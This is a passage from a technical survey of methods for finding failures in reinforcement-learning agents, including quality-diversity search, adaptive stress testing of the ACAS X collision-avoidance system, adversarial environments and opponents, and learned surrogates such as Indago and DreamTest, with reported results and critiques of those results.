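Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward and searches for behaviour unlike that in earlier runs. They gave every method 5,000 tests and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

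| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. The evidence that it found more kinds of failure is weaker. In Lunar Lander, its failures filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but there was no significant difference on the other two tasks, including BipedalWalker.

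Even the Lunar Lander result depends on what counts as a different failure. The final states of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft first touched the ground in many different places but then hit the same edge of the landscape. A developer trying to improve the craft's approach would count several problems here, while one trying to stop it from hitting that edge would count only one.

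The choice of descriptors also affects how many failures the search finds. On BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors, including the robot's average distance from the goal and the angle of its body. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing. Novelty Search's results varied more, from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, so it is a risky choice for a tester who does not know which descriptors work well.

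Quality-diversity search needs a simulator in which the tester can set the starting situation and random seed, and enough information about each run to calculate the descriptors. It doesn't need access to the agent's internals. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) later combined diversity search with a learned failure predictor, and reported up to 83% more unique failures on a driving task than a search using the predictor alone.

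### Using human knowledge of what is hard

Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which uses no reward. It is based on the observation that people can often tell which versions of a task are difficult. For example, Cart Pole is harder when the cart and pole start at higher speeds, and Lunar Lander is harder when the craft gets a stronger initial push. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, because the car then has no momentum.

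Eniser and colleagues' metamorphic tests showed that an agent can pass on a hard start and still fail on an easier one. Prior Random Testing therefore tests the difficult regions first but also spreads its tests evenly, by placing each new one in the least-tested part of the configuration space.

Suppose a configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at 1, the point farthest from its nearest existing test, at a distance of 0.3. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The following test goes at 0.5, because the midpoint between 0.7 and 1 is only 0.15 from either of them.

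The method therefore favours the edges of the range, which is useful when extreme settings are the hardest. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be in the middle, so Lin and colleagues rearrange the range by mapping each value t up to 0.5 to 0.5 − t and each larger value to 1.5 − t. This moves tests at both 0 and 1 to 0.5 and preserves the even spacing elsewhere.

Each test's position is partly random, and a setting called λ controls how close it tends to be to the calculated position. With λ = 1, a new test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the chosen gap. With λ = 20, the value Lin and colleagues use, it falls very close to the calculated position about 89% of the time.

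Finding the emptiest point becomes very difficult when a configuration has many numbers, so the method sets them one at a time. It starts with the number that has the largest relative gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values for that number, sets the remaining number with the largest gap in those tests, and repeats until the configuration is complete. With two numbers and about 100 earlier tests, it keeps roughly the closest ten for the second choice.

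Lin and colleagues measured the average number of tests before the first failure over 20 repetitions. The last column gives the best result among MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, diffusion-based generation and MAP-Elites.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 658 (diffusion) |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 567 (MAP-Elites) |
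| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 (MDPFuzz) |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 (CureFuzz) |

These averages support Lin and colleagues' claim that their method cuts the number of tests needed to find a failure by more than half compared with random testing. The reduction ranges from 58% in Humanoid to 87% in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The Humanoid figure may be too high, because the 20 repetitions of random testing seem to have been unlucky. They took 1,261 tests on average to find a failure, but a rate of 112 failures in 100,000 tests implies an average of about 893, which would make the reduction 41%. The method's advantages over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites on Humanoid were not statistically significant.

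MDPFuzz's lead in Mountain Car depends on leaving out the 2,000 passing random tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz before they started counting. With these included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,096 tests to find its first failure, close to the average for random testing. In Cart Pole, 2,000 random tests would be expected to reveal four or five failures, so a tester who wanted only one would usually have found it before fuzzing began. But fuzzers are designed to find many failures, and the time to the first does not measure how well they do this.

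The human judgement about Mountain Car was also slightly wrong. Failures were concentrated around a starting position of −0.3, while the method prioritised −0.5. Prior Random Testing still needed only about a fifth as many tests as random testing. A badly wrong judgement would probably require more tests, since the early ones would go to regions where the agent is reliable.

Lin and colleagues checked whether these judgements depend on how the agent was trained. For each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, they tested three agents trained with different algorithms. In every task, they found clusters of failures in the regions they had expected to be difficult, along with scattered failures elsewhere. Spacing tests evenly helps find the scattered failures, but it becomes less useful as the number of settings grows. Humanoid has 47 settings, and testing every combination of their two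 extremes would take about 140 trillion tests.

Prior Random Testing needs less access than the other three methods because the tester only has to set the starting configuration and judge the result. However, it takes configurations made of numbers with fixed limits. For the parking agent, the car's position fits this format, but the list of occupied bays does not because it has no natural order. The car's heading poses a different problem: 0 and 1 represent the same direction, but the method would treat them as opposite extremes.

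Prior Random Testing chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones, so a tester can list all the tests in advance. This would suit a physical robot, because someone could prepare the starting positions in a convenient order. For the same reason, the method does not search around a failure after finding one. Lin and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that do, so that Prior Random Testing finds the first failure in a region and another method finds the rest.

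## Adversaries that change the environment

The searches described so far mostly choose how an episode begins. Some failures depend on later events, such as a driver ahead braking just as the fog thickens, and a starting position can't specify that timing. To find such failures, a tester can let a second program, called an adversary, control part of the environment. The adversary acts throughout the episode and learns over many episodes which changes make the agent fail.

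An adversary with enough control can make any agent fail, so each method needs a way to rule out failures that are unavoidable or too far-fetched to matter.

### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on the aircraft system ACAS X, looks for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. It needs a disturbance model p(x | s), which gives the probability of each disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. A disturbance can be a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's decision. The adversary chooses one at every step, and its reward is

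R(s, x) = R_E, if the episode has ended in a failure,

R(s, x) = −d, if the episode has ended without one,

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

R_E is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure. The miss distance d lets the search rank safe episodes, because an episode that came closer to a failure receives a smaller penalty.

The third line steers the search towards likely disturbances. The logarithm of a probability is close to zero for a likely event and very negative for an unlikely one. Reinforcement learning adds rewards together, whereas the probability of a whole path is a product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

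log p₀ + log p₁ + log p₂ + … = log(p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …).

Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore also the most probable.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a car in five steps. At each step, the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.09 or jumps backwards with probability 0.01. The table compares three paths, with R_E set to 100.

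| Path | Result | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops once, otherwise walks on | Collision | 0.059 | −2.8 | 97.2 |
| Jumps back twice, otherwise walks on | Collision | 0.00007 | −9.5 | 90.5 |
| Walks on throughout | Car misses by 3 metres | 0.59 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

Both collisions score higher than the safe crossing, and the collision with one stop scores higher than the one with two jumps. A developer would want to see the collision with one stop, since pedestrians often hesitate. If R_E were zero, the safe crossing would score −3.5 and the collision with two jumps −9.5, so an adversary that had found only that collision would report no failure. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty.

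The most likely path does not always belong to the most common kind of failure. For example, one kind of collision could happen in only one way, with probability 0.001, and another in 50 ways, each with probability 0.0001. The second kind would be five times as common, but the search would report the first because its single path is more likely than any of the other 50.

Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the log-probability in their pedestrian example with a penalty equal to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean, scaled by its usual spread. Episodes without a collision also incurred a penalty of 100,000, plus 10,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian. The Mahalanobis distance is a convenient substitute, but it can rank sequences of disturbances differently from the log-probability. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-probability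 falls with the square of the distance. Two disturbances at distance 2 are therefore jointly more likely than one at distance 3 and one at 0, because 4 + 4 is less than 9 + 0. The unsquared distances add up to 4 and 3, so the less likely pair receives the smaller penalty.

### Searching for aircraft collisions

In the ACAS X study, the adversary was a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of choices and spends more time on the promising branches. Because the system hid its state, the choices were random seeds. Each iteration of the search ran one episode:

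1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds that earlier episodes have tried. At each step, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average return after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
2. Now and then, try a new seed instead. The number of seeds at each point may grow only slowly. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
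3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the episode with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the whole path if it has the best return so far.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of American airspace based on radar data. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed the system's instructions to climb or descend, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The sensors had no errors.

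The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters when given 2,000 iterations for each. Random sampling with the same computing time found none at any of the budgets compared. In a separate test with three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

The search found a failure from 18% of the starting situations, but this figure is a poor guide to how often aircraft would collide. In about six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had an estimated near-collision probability of 0.00017 per encounter. The other 82 encounters are also inconclusive, because the search may have missed a failure or there may have been none.

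In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the pilot climbed from below towards the other aircraft. Some of the three-aircraft failures occurred because the systems coordinate in pairs. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

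Other failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot suddenly diving towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered these failures even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out. The search can only find the most likely failure according to the disturbance model, so if that model is wrong, the failure it finds may not be the most likely one in reality.

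The method also requires many simulated steps. Each episode lasted up to 50, so 2,000 iterations could take 100,000 for one starting situation. A simple flight model can run these with little compute, but on a physical robot, the adversary would need to choose gusts of wind or sensor errors that nobody can control.

### Failures that another system avoids

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, does not. They ran two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and gave both the same seeds. The adversary earned R_E when ACAS X failed and lost R_E when TCAS failed. It also gained reward if the aircraft with TCAS passed farther apart, and the total reward included the log-probabilities of both paths.

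This search found ACAS X failures in 10 of 2,700 starting situations. With the roles reversed, it found TCAS failures in 22, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. In some of the ACAS X failures, the system warned later than TCAS did. Late warnings reduce unnecessary alerts but leave less time to react when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

If the older system, TCAS, passes, that suggests the failure was avoidable but does not prove it. Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can then produce different pilot behaviour. TCAS may have passed partly because its encounter was easier.

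### Changing traffic and weather during a drive

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) presented MORLOT, an adversary that tries to make a driving system break several requirements within one time budget. They used it in the CARLA simulator to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera images and laser measurements. TransFuser had to stay in its lane, obey traffic lights, arrive on time, and avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects such as signs.

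At each step, MORLOT makes one small change or does nothing. It can adjust the throttle or steering of the vehicle in front, the speed or direction of a pedestrian, or the rain, fog and light. For most requirements, its reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, and 1,000,000 once a violation occurs.

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the total future reward expected from each action in each state. It has a separate table for each requirement. At every step, it uses the table for the requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step among those not yet violated, assuming that this one is closest to a violation.

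Unlike adaptive stress testing, MORLOT does not favour likely events. Ul Haq and colleagues kept the changes small so that every scenario would be physically possible, and added rules against trivial failures such as a pedestrian running into the car. They accept that the scenarios may still be improbable but argue that a safety test should include cases such as a vehicle with an incapacitated driver.

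MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than random changes and two evolutionary searches on all three routes tested, with ten four-hour runs on each route. The clearest difference was in collisions with the vehicle in front. MORLOT caused at least one in every run on the straight and left-turn routes and in two of the ten runs on the right-turn route, while the other methods caused none.

### The replication of MORLOT

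Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that this difference between MORLOT and random testing came from how the software counted collisions. CARLA's sensors detect collisions directly, but in many of these collisions the measured distance between the two objects was slightly above zero. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected a collision, so these collisions counted. The default set-up for random testing used only the measured distance, so most collisions went unrecorded.

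Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing both ways, with 20 four-hour runs for each method on each route. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, sensors counted | Random testing, sensors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors counted, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly in the requirements they broke or in how quickly they broke them. The replication did not rerun the two evolutionary searches. They had also recorded no collisions with other vehicles in the original study, so the same problem may have affected them.

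MORLOT had hardly learned anything. Ul Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a 10-by-10 grid and rounding the speeds, so that similar situations would share a row in the table. But Giamattei and colleagues found that the code stored each state as a string of 19 continuous values. The agent rarely met exactly the same values twice, so it could rarely use earlier entries, and the table grew by almost one row per step.

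The choice between requirements caused a second problem. Fixed objects by the road were often near enough to earn a high reward, but the car almost never hit one. After making the car violate the easy requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its budget trying to make it hit a sign. Treating requirements as separate goals is also questionable because most collisions with the vehicle in front also involved a lane violation. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses requirements that depend on each other.

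### What a better learner found

To see whether a better adversary would help, Giamattei and colleagues gave it a single goal, a collision with the vehicle in front, and replaced the Q-learning table with a deep Q-network. This neural network estimates the value of each action from the continuous state, so experience in one state also affects its choices in similar ones. The deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. Table-based Q-learning again did no better than random testing on any route.

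The adversary's reward explains the poor result. It earned up to about 100 points per step for being close to the tested car, and 1,000,000 points for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it mostly learned to get close. On the right-turn route, steering towards the tested car also made the vehicle in front hit obstacles and block the lane, which led to collisions. On the left-turn route, the cars got closer but seldom collided. The random adversary did better there because its steering changes tended to cancel out, and a vehicle that drove straight on hit an obstacle at the start of the bend.

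The collisions on all three routes had much the same cause. The vehicle in front stopped partly in the lane, often after hitting an obstacle, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. This is a serious weakness, since a careful driver could probably handle the same situation. But a method that causes twice as many of these collisions has not necessarily found another weakness.

Learning also takes up limited simulator time. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a CARLA simulation took five minutes on average, so about 48 episodes fit in four hours. Giamattei and colleagues' adversary acted mostly at random for the first 50 minutes and found failures no faster than random testing during that time. An adversary that needs long training is therefore worth using only if the tester plans to keep running it afterwards.

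### Mazes designed to defeat an agent

An adversary can also design the whole environment before the episode begins. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, a type of agent that had reached human-level performance on average. They optimised the mazes' structure to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Many of the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different network architectures.

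Different agents can fail on the same simple maze, so a panel of reference agents might wrongly discard it as unsolvable. An ordinary path-finding algorithm is a better check because it can show whether a route to the goal exists, but few tasks have a check that takes so little computation.

A generator needs a check that the task can still be solved, or it may make the task impossible. In *Learning to Design Games* (2017), an agent tries to cross a grid in as few steps as possible, while the generator arranges walls to maximise the number of steps. Without a further rule, the generator would do best by walling off the exit. A second version gave each cell a probability of blocking the agent, so that the generator could make small adjustments instead of adding or removing whole walls.

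PAIRED, a training method from 2020, uses two agents to discourage impossible environments. A third network designs a maze, both agents attempt it, and the designer's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. An impossible maze gives the designer no reward because both agents score zero. The reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the designer has to find new weaknesses as the first agent improves. Lee and colleagues' comparison of ACAS X with TCAS applies the same idea to two finished systems.

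### Why training and testing need different adversaries

Training uses difficult environments only to produce a better policy. The designer has to keep adjusting them as the agent changes, because a maze that was useful earlier may become too easy. An occasional impossible maze just wastes some training time.

In testing, the agent's weights stay fixed, and the output is a set of environments in which it fails. A developer needs to be able to reproduce each failure, know that it was avoidable and preferably know how likely it is. The search should also continue after it finds one weakness. In training, the agent can learn to overcome that weakness, which forces the adversary to find another. The environment designer from a method such as PAIRED could be reused with a frozen agent, but it might then produce the same kind of maze repeatedly.

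Some training methods search for failures, as a test does, but use the results for training. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) presents IWOCS, which identifies worst-case transition functions for the current policy one after another and uses them to guide the search for a robust policy. Each training problem is static, meaning that the environment's rules do not change while the agent learns.

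The two uses can also interfere with each other. An agent trained against a particular generator has been trained on the environments that generator tends to produce, so passing a test built with the same generator may show only that the agent learned to handle those environments. A tester should use a different adversary, or at least one trained from scratch against the finished agent.

### Opponents trained against a fixed agent

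In a two-player game, the most important part of an agent's environment is the other player. Gleave and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to beat fixed agents in simulated robot games. The agents had learned by self-play, practising against versions of themselves, and were among the best available. Because an agent under test no longer learns, the new opponent can treat it as part of the environment and train by ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the agent's network.

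Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that reliably beat the tested agents, even though the opponents trained for less than 3% as many time steps as those agents had. In one game, the trained opponent never stood up and its movements looked almost random, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

This result is informative because the opponent cannot stand. Such an opponent should be easier to beat than a normal one, so an agent that loses to it probably has a weakness that self-play never exposed. Losing to a stronger player would not be evidence of such a weakness. Metamorphic testing relies on the same reasoning. However, nobody has proved that the game is easier when the opponent lies down.

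How much the weakness matters depends on which opponents the agent will face. An opponent is unlikely to flail on the ground in that particular way by chance, so adaptive stress testing would rank the failure very low. But if people can profit from beating the agent, they can search for such a weakness and use it every time, which makes likelihood under normal conditions a poor measure of the risk.

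The tester must control the opponent at every step and run many episodes. For an agent that trained for a billion steps, even 3% of the original training is 30 million steps, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on two physical robots.

### False observations

All these adversaries change what happens in the world, and the agent receives a true observation of the result. An attack on the agent's observations changes only what the agent observes. The policy acts on o + δ instead of the true observation o, and the attacker chooses δ within a fixed limit, often one so small that a person would not notice the change. For example, when the car ahead is ten metres away, an altered camera image can lead the network to act as if the distance were different.

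Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on worst-case changes computed for a particular policy. Small changes disrupt a policy along more directions than that research implied, and a tester can find these directions by more natural means, without access to the network or its gradients.

Tests that falsify an agent's observations measure its robustness to bad inputs, for example from a damaged camera or deliberate tampering. An agent can pass every test with true observations and still fail badly under a small attack. It can also resist the attacks but drive into a stopped car that it observes correctly. A combined count of the two kinds of failure would therefore have no clear meaning.

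Fog is a change to the environment, even though it alters the camera image, because the image correctly shows a foggy road. Sensor noise is harder to classify. Adaptive stress testing can treat it as a disturbance, in which case the adversary gives the agent false readings but receives a larger penalty for less probable ones. An observation attack usually limits only the size of the change, so the attacker receives no extra penalty for a pattern of errors that no real sensor would produce.

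## Predicting failures to save simulator runs

A good agent passes nearly every test, so a method that has to run each test to learn its outcome uses most of its simulator time on tests that pass. A surrogate is a learned model that predicts a test's outcome without running it. If a prediction takes a millisecond and an episode takes 20 seconds, a tester can score 20,000 candidate tests in the time of one run, then run only the few that the surrogate rates most likely to fail. STARLA's random forest also predicts failures, but it needs a list of the states in an episode. The surrogates in this section need only the environment configuration, so they can score a test before it starts.

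A surrogate can save simulator runs even if most of the failures it predicts don't occur. Suppose 1% of random configurations make the agent fail, compared with 10% of those the surrogate ranks as most likely to cause failure. Testing the top-ranked configurations then finds ten times as many failures per run as testing random ones.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell so rarely that collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes. They therefore took their examples of failure from training, when weaker versions of the same agent failed often. They used those episodes to train a predictor to estimate how likely a failure was from a given starting situation.

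The search draws a large batch of random starting situations, scores them all and runs the finished agent on the one with the highest score. If the agent passes, the process repeats. Uesato and colleagues tested this on simulated driving and the humanoid. For the median agent, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other. The search took minutes to hours, while standard evaluation took days.

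The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations. This is plausible for a humanoid that starts off balance, which is hard for any version of the agent. It is less plausible for a fault that develops late in training, because the log contains few examples of it.

The saving also depends on how rare failures are. If an agent fails with probability p, random testing needs 1/p runs on average to find a failure and a perfect predictor needs one, so no predictor can reduce the number of runs by more than a factor of 1/p. Biagiola and Tonella later tried the same screening method on agents that failed about once in 100 random tests, which made a factor of 3,100 impossible. Screening found about 13 failures per 100 runs in parking and 5 in driving. On their humanoid it found about one, no more than random testing after rounding. They suggest that random sampling rarely draws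 a difficult start when a configuration consists of 47 continuous numbers, so even a good predictor has few difficult starts to select.

A predictor can also reduce the number of simulator runs needed to estimate the overall failure rate, if the tester applies the weighting mentioned earlier. Suppose a search picks crowded car parks 20 times as often as random testing would, and finds 40 failures in 1,000 tests, all of them in crowded car parks. Each failure then counts as 1/20, so the estimated failure rate is 0.2% instead of 4%. A poor predictor makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every configuration has some chance of being selected. The search must also choose at random with known probabilities, because the tester cannot correct the result this way if the search always runs the top-ranked candidate.

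### Indago: building bad configurations

Screening can select only from randomly sampled configurations. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, instead uses a surrogate to construct difficult configurations step by step.

The surrogate is a small neural network that classifies configurations as likely passes or likely failures. For the parking agent, its input is the configuration written as 24 numbers, including a 0 or 1 for each of the 20 bays. It learns from the configurations and outcomes of episodes in the training log. Biagiola and Tonella discarded the first part of the log, up to half of it for the parking agent, because an agent that has just begun to learn fails in almost every configuration.

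The remaining episodes are mostly passes, so a network could reach high accuracy by always predicting a pass. To prevent this, each episode was given a weight of N / (2n), where N is the total number of episodes and n is the number with the same outcome. With 20 failures among 1,000 episodes, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass about 0.51, so failures and passes have equal total weight.

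The classifiers were still inaccurate. On held-out episodes, 24% of the failures that the parking classifier predicted were real, and it caught 17% of all real failures. These figures were 25% and 12% for the driving classifier, and 62% and 48% for the humanoid classifier.

Indago searches for configurations that the classifier gives a high failure score. One of its two search methods, hill climbing, makes several altered copies of a configuration, keeps the one that scores highest, and repeats this for 5 seconds, or 30 seconds in driving. It can use the classifier's gradients to decide which setting to alter and in which direction, which doesn't require access to the agent's weights. For example, suppose the agent failed in a crowded car park during training but now parks there safely. If the gradient is largest for the car's heading, Indago changes the heading, and the agent may no longer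 be able to turn into its bay.

The other method, a genetic algorithm, also swaps parts between configurations, for example by moving one car park's arrangement of parked cars to another. Both methods can start from random configurations or from failures recorded in the log. For the results in the table, both used gradients to guide their changes. Each method proposed 100 tests, and the figures show the average number of failures over ten repetitions.

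| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Screening random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random starts | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random starts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing from recorded failures, which on average found about 50% more failures than screening. The genetic algorithm found many more, but they were less varied, and its 42 driving failures were heavily concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

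Much of Indago's advantage came from starting its searches at recorded failures. From random starts, hill climbing beat screening only on the humanoid, and the genetic algorithm did not beat screening on any task.

A log may also contain too few failures to train a classifier. To study this, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents in easier environments, which left only 17 usable failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log. They replaced the classifier with a model that predicts how close an episode came to failing, measured by the episode's length in parking, the humanoid's height, or the car's distance from the centre of the track in driving. Guided by this model, hill climbing from random starts found 12 failures in humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 3 in each when guided by the classifier. In parking it found 3 with either model, perhaps because an episode can be long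 when the car starts far from its bay, even if it was not close to failing.

They also trained the agents further on the failing configurations to check that the failures were avoidable. The agents learned to pass them all, which is direct evidence that the tests were solvable. This check requires access to the agent's training process, which a tester who bought the agent would not have.

### Adding variety to the search

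Indago-Nexus, by Bartlett and colleagues, searches for configurations that have a high predicted chance of failure and, as a second goal, differ from the tests it has already selected.

Suppose candidate A has a failure score of 0.9 and a distance of 1 from the selected tests, B has 0.8 and 5, and C has 0.7 and 4. The search can discard C because B is better on both measures, but neither A nor B is better than the other on both. Indago-Nexus can select the candidate with the highest failure score, which is A, or the best compromise, which is arguably B because its score is only slightly lower and it is much farther from the selected tests. In the parking task, one version of the tool found a median of seven kinds of failure with the compromise rule and four with the highest-score rule.

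Indago-Nexus found more kinds of parking failure than Indago's genetic algorithm (seven compared with five), but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds compared with three, though this varied greatly between runs. On the humanoid, both found only one kind. These numbers are medians over 50 runs.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than Indago. But Indago's times were almost identical in every run, with an interquartile range of 0.03 around a median of 150.53 in parking. Times to a chance event should vary much more, so the comparison may partly reflect how long each tool was set to search before running a test.

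### Imagining the episode with DreamTest

These surrogates make predictions directly from a configuration, without representing what happens in between. DreamTest first predicts the whole episode with a world model, a learned model that predicts, step by step, how an environment responds to actions. The world model learns from the observations, actions and rewards in the training log, none of which Indago uses.

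*DreamTest* calls the predicted episodes "imagined", because neither the simulator nor the agent runs. To score a configuration, the model works as follows:

1. One network turns the configuration into a starting state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Part of the state is random, so the same configuration can lead to different episodes.
2. A second network predicts the agent's next action. It learned to do this by copying the actions in the log.
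3. A third network combines the state, the action and the configuration to produce the next state. It receives the configuration again at every step, so that the shape of a road, for example, is still available when the imagined car reaches a bend.
4. Two more networks predict the probability that the episode ends at this step and the probability that it has failed if it does.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

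The score combines the two predictions from step 4. If d_t is the probability that an episode still running at step t ends there, and y_t is the failure prediction for that step, the score of one imagined episode is the sum over all steps of

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − d_(t−1)) × d_t × y_t.

The terms in brackets give the chance that the episode has lasted until step t. Suppose an episode has ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9.

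| Step | Chance of reaching it | Chance of ending there | Failure prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

The score is 0.785. A plain average of the three failure predictions would be 0.63, because it would weight the first step as heavily as the others even though the episode rarely ends there. The weighting matters because the failure network learns only from the last step of each recorded episode, so its prediction for a step means little unless the episode is likely to end at that step.

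DreamTest averages the score over several imagined episodes. These averages are useful only for ranking configurations, because the training data contained extra copies of the failures. A result of 0.785, for example, does not mean that the agent fails 78.5% of the time.

### When the log is out of date

A training log records how the agent performed during training, and the agent may have improved since. To measure the effect, the DreamTest researchers reran 4,547 parking configurations with the finished agent. It passed 71 that it had failed during training and failed 20 that it had passed, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

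Only 2% of the labels were wrong, but most of the wrong labels were recorded failures. A failure rate of 2.6% implies about 118 recorded failures, so roughly 60% of them were no longer failures. A surrogate tested against the old labels would be scored as correct for predicting problems that training had already fixed.

In the other two tasks, many labels changed in both directions. Of the 10,658 humanoid configurations, 439 changed from failure to pass and 406 from pass to failure. Of the 5,162 configurations in DonkeyCar, the driving simulator Biagiola and Tonella used, 227 changed from failure to pass and 291 from pass to failure. Improvement during training can't explain why so many passes became failures. Chance may be part of the reason, because these are the two simulators in which Biagiola and Tonella got different results on repeated runs. *DreamTest* acknowledges that labels from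 single runs are noisy, so some of the new labels are probably wrong too.

### When a search returns failures it already knew

Starting a search from recorded failures can also inflate the number of failures it appears to discover. Indago's hill climbing keeps the original configuration if no altered copy scores higher, so the test it proposes can be the recorded failure itself. If the agent fails on it again, a simple count of failures includes it, although the tester could have found it in the log.

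Copies of failures already in the log can greatly inflate the failure count. When DreamTest guided a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, the agent failed on an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests, but 33 of those failures were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new.

Rerunning the log compares well with searching when a tester counts every failure. Biagiola and Tonella found 31 parking failures this way, more than with either of their recommended searches. Rerunning found only one failure on the humanoid and 13 in driving, where hill climbing found 11 and the genetic algorithm found 42. They advise developers to use both searches and reruns, because the two found failures in different parts of the configuration space. Using both is sensible for a developer who wants a list of current failures, but it doesn't show how well a surrogate finds unknown ones.

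*DreamTest* therefore counts only new failures, those whose configuration differs from every recorded failure after all numbers are rounded to four decimal places. This excludes exact copies, but near copies can still count as new. Shifting the starting position of the agent's car by a millimetre could be enough, so the variety of the failures still matters.

### How much DreamTest improved the predictions

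The evaluation compared DreamTest with five surrogates that use only the configuration, including Indago's classifier. It used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each ranked failures above passes. Precision is the proportion of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the proportion of real failures that the surrogate predicts. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate. The table uses the labels from the finished agents.

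| Task | Random ranking | Best other surrogate | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

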